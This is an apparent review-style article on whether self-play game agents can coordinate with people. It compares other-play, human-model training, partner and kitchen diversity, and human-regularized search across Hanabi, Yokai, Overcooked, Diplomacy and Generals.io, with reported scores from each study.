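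The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starts. A good cross-play score therefore doesn't guarantee good play with people. Similar training can lead separate agents to the same convention even if no human uses it.

### How far other-play carries over

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) widens the set of relabellings to include some that change the rules but preserve the expected score of the best self-play policies. Agents trained with only 11 of these also coordinated well in cross-play. Applying the new relabellings after training improved cross-play even in groups of agents trained without them.

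Other-play is meant for teams that agree on a method but write their own programs. Most studies test it with one program and several random starts, which could make cross-play look easier than it is. To check this, Wolski and colleagues used other-play to train agents for Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They tried 22 implementations, with eight training runs each, and kept the 11 that scored at least 5 in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

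In Hanabi and Yokai, the gap between separately trained agents has become small, at least when they share a training method that discourages private conventions. The Yokai result may understate this gap, because one team made all the implementations by varying the settings of the same algorithm, and independent programmers might interpret other-play differently. The Yokai study also did not include people.

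### Overcooked

In Carroll and colleagues' version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, earning 20 points per soup. The cooks have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other.

Carroll and colleagues trained separate agents for five kitchens. They also recorded people playing together and trained two models of human play, each on half of the recordings. They used the first model to train agents and the second to test them. The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the second model, often no better than an agent that imitated people. An agent trained to cooperate with the first model did far better with the second than the self-play agents did.

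Part of the drop occurred because the human models were weaker players than the agents. To account for this, the researchers trained another agent with the model used for testing. This agent scored much higher than the self-play agents did with the same partner, so the partner's weakness cannot explain the whole drop.

In a test with 60 people, each person played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulated tests. Carroll and colleagues think the advantage was smaller because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the human models could not do.

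Some of these habits were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for its partner to take soup from it while the partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen where the cooks walk around a central counter, self-play agents acted as if traffic always went in one particular direction for each part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

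### Training with varied partners and kitchens

Methods that don't use human data may also help. One of them, fictitious co-play, trains an agent with partners from separate self-play runs, including unfinished versions that play less well. But the group may still lack partners with human preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes extra moves, so the self-play partners make only onion soup. An agent trained with them spoils the soup when a person prefers to cook with tomatoes.

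A more deliberate approach is to train partners that use different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people playing in Coordination Ring averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. CoMeDi was the only agent tested that exceeded that score. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and came from a single kitchen.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent on many kitchens might make self-play produce more general ways of cooperating. Later work by Jha and colleagues supported this idea, but their agents did not perform well when they combined varied kitchens with varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined the two successfully in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They trained a group of partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, then trained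 a new agent, CECP, with those partners in similar kitchens. CECP also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting, to some extent, what its partner will do.

CECP did not train on the five original kitchens, but its average cross-play score on them was higher than that of the older methods, which trained separately on each one. On another 100 kitchens that no agent had trained on, the older methods failed, and CECP did better than an agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens.

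Varied partners still matter in a second task, a spatial version of the button game. Two players move around a grid with two goals and are rewarded only if both go to the same one. Self-play with varied goal locations produced an agent that coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both the locations and the partners were new, it scored about half as much as CECP. Varying the locations did not stop agents from developing private conventions.

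Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play with six agents in Coordination Ring and one other kitchen. Teams with CECP scored significantly higher than teams with any of the other agents, including CoMeDi. People also rated CECP the most adaptable and the least frustrating. If CoMeDi was slightly better than an expert human partner in Coordination Ring, CECP may be too. But the two studies used different participants and versions of the agents, so this needs a direct comparison. The gap with human partners has clearly narrowed in Overcooked, though it remains uncertain whether it has closed in more than one kitchen.

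### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players cannot talk but still need one another's help. A unit can support another player's attack, and because everyone reveals their orders at the same time, the support works only if it exactly matches the attack.

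In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play from a random start. They first tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. They invited top players and let them practise against DORA as much as they liked. In 26 official games, DORA won all 13 as Austria and averaged a score of 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

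Like KataGo, DORA was still exploitable. An opponent trained specifically against it won 90.5 per cent of games.

The seven-player game gave very different results. A player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. If three players are left with 16, 12 and 6 centres, they score 59, 33 and 8 per cent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent. The table shows the results when one agent played with six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games.

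| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

Each of the two DORA runs did badly when surrounded by copies of the other. A difference in strength alone would not explain this, because the stronger run should have scored more than 14.3 per cent among copies of the weaker one. The most likely explanation is that the runs developed incompatible conventions, so a lone outsider could not coordinate with the rest.

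### Keeping Diplomacy play close to human play

Starting from a network that imitates people does not fully solve the problem, because the agent can drift away from human play as training continues. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore added a penalty for departing from human play. Each player in the search maximises

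expected score − λ · D(π, τ)

π is the player's policy, τ is a fixed model of human play, and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π and τ are identical and grows as π gives more probability to actions that people rarely choose. After a long search, the probability of an action becomes proportional to τ · exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected score.

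Suppose people choose action A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 more. The player chooses B about 23 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with λ = 0.01. A smaller λ therefore lets the player depart further from human habits for the same gain.

During search, the new agent, Diplodocus, draws a random λ for each player, so it allows for anything from very human-like to very calculating play. After the first turn, it chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, which makes the penalty almost irrelevant, so it does not imitate people closely itself. The main change is in what it expects from others, both during search and in the self-play games from which it learns.

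Two versions of Diplodocus played in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. Diplodocus-High, which trained with stronger penalties on average, scored 27 per cent, and Diplodocus-Low scored 26 per cent. DORA scored 13 per cent, about average for a seven-player game, and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

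With 50 games per agent, the difference between Diplodocus and DORA is too large to be luck. A third agent, trained only to play well against a model that imitates people, scored 23 per cent, which is too close to Diplodocus's score to show which is stronger. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. But in this form of Diplomacy, an agent trained with human data played as well as expert players, while DORA, trained without any, did not.

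### Generals.io

The best recent evidence that self-play can do without human data comes from Generals.io, a competitive game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, or general. Each player sees only the cells near its own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent that began by playing at random, with no human games and no reward except for winning or losing. It always trained against the current version of itself. Early in training, the two generals started close together, because an agent moving at random would almost never find a distant one.

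Straka reports in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026) that the agent won 199 games and lost 70 against the two highest-ranked human players, a lead of about 180 Elo points. Both players knew they were facing a program. In two months on the public ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and was first in all ten weekly standings.

An updated count by Straka and colleagues, up to 20 September 2026, gives the agent a win–loss record of 189–67 against one of the two players and 32–18 against the other. If this includes all the earlier games, the agent won 22 of the 37 additional games and lost 15. That is a lower win rate than before. The players might have been learning to beat the agent, but the drop could also be due to chance or to counting games from the players' other accounts.

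An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid imitated human games before it trained by self-play. It reached the top 25 but won about 10 per cent of games against the very best players. The earlier agent learned from about 143 million samples and the new one from 260 billion steps of play, and the network and training method also changed, so comparing the two doesn't show that imitation was harmful.

The record shows that the agent copes well with the strategies people use on the ladder. Straka and colleagues did not train an adversary against the agent, so the record doesn't establish that it is hard to exploit. The record also doesn't contradict the results from Hanabi and Diplomacy, because a two-player contest doesn't require the agent to share any convention with its opponent. Generals.io also has a two-versus-two mode, which the simulator supports but the agent has not trained on. Pairing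 a self-play agent with a human teammate in that mode would test how well it coordinates with people under nearly the same rules.
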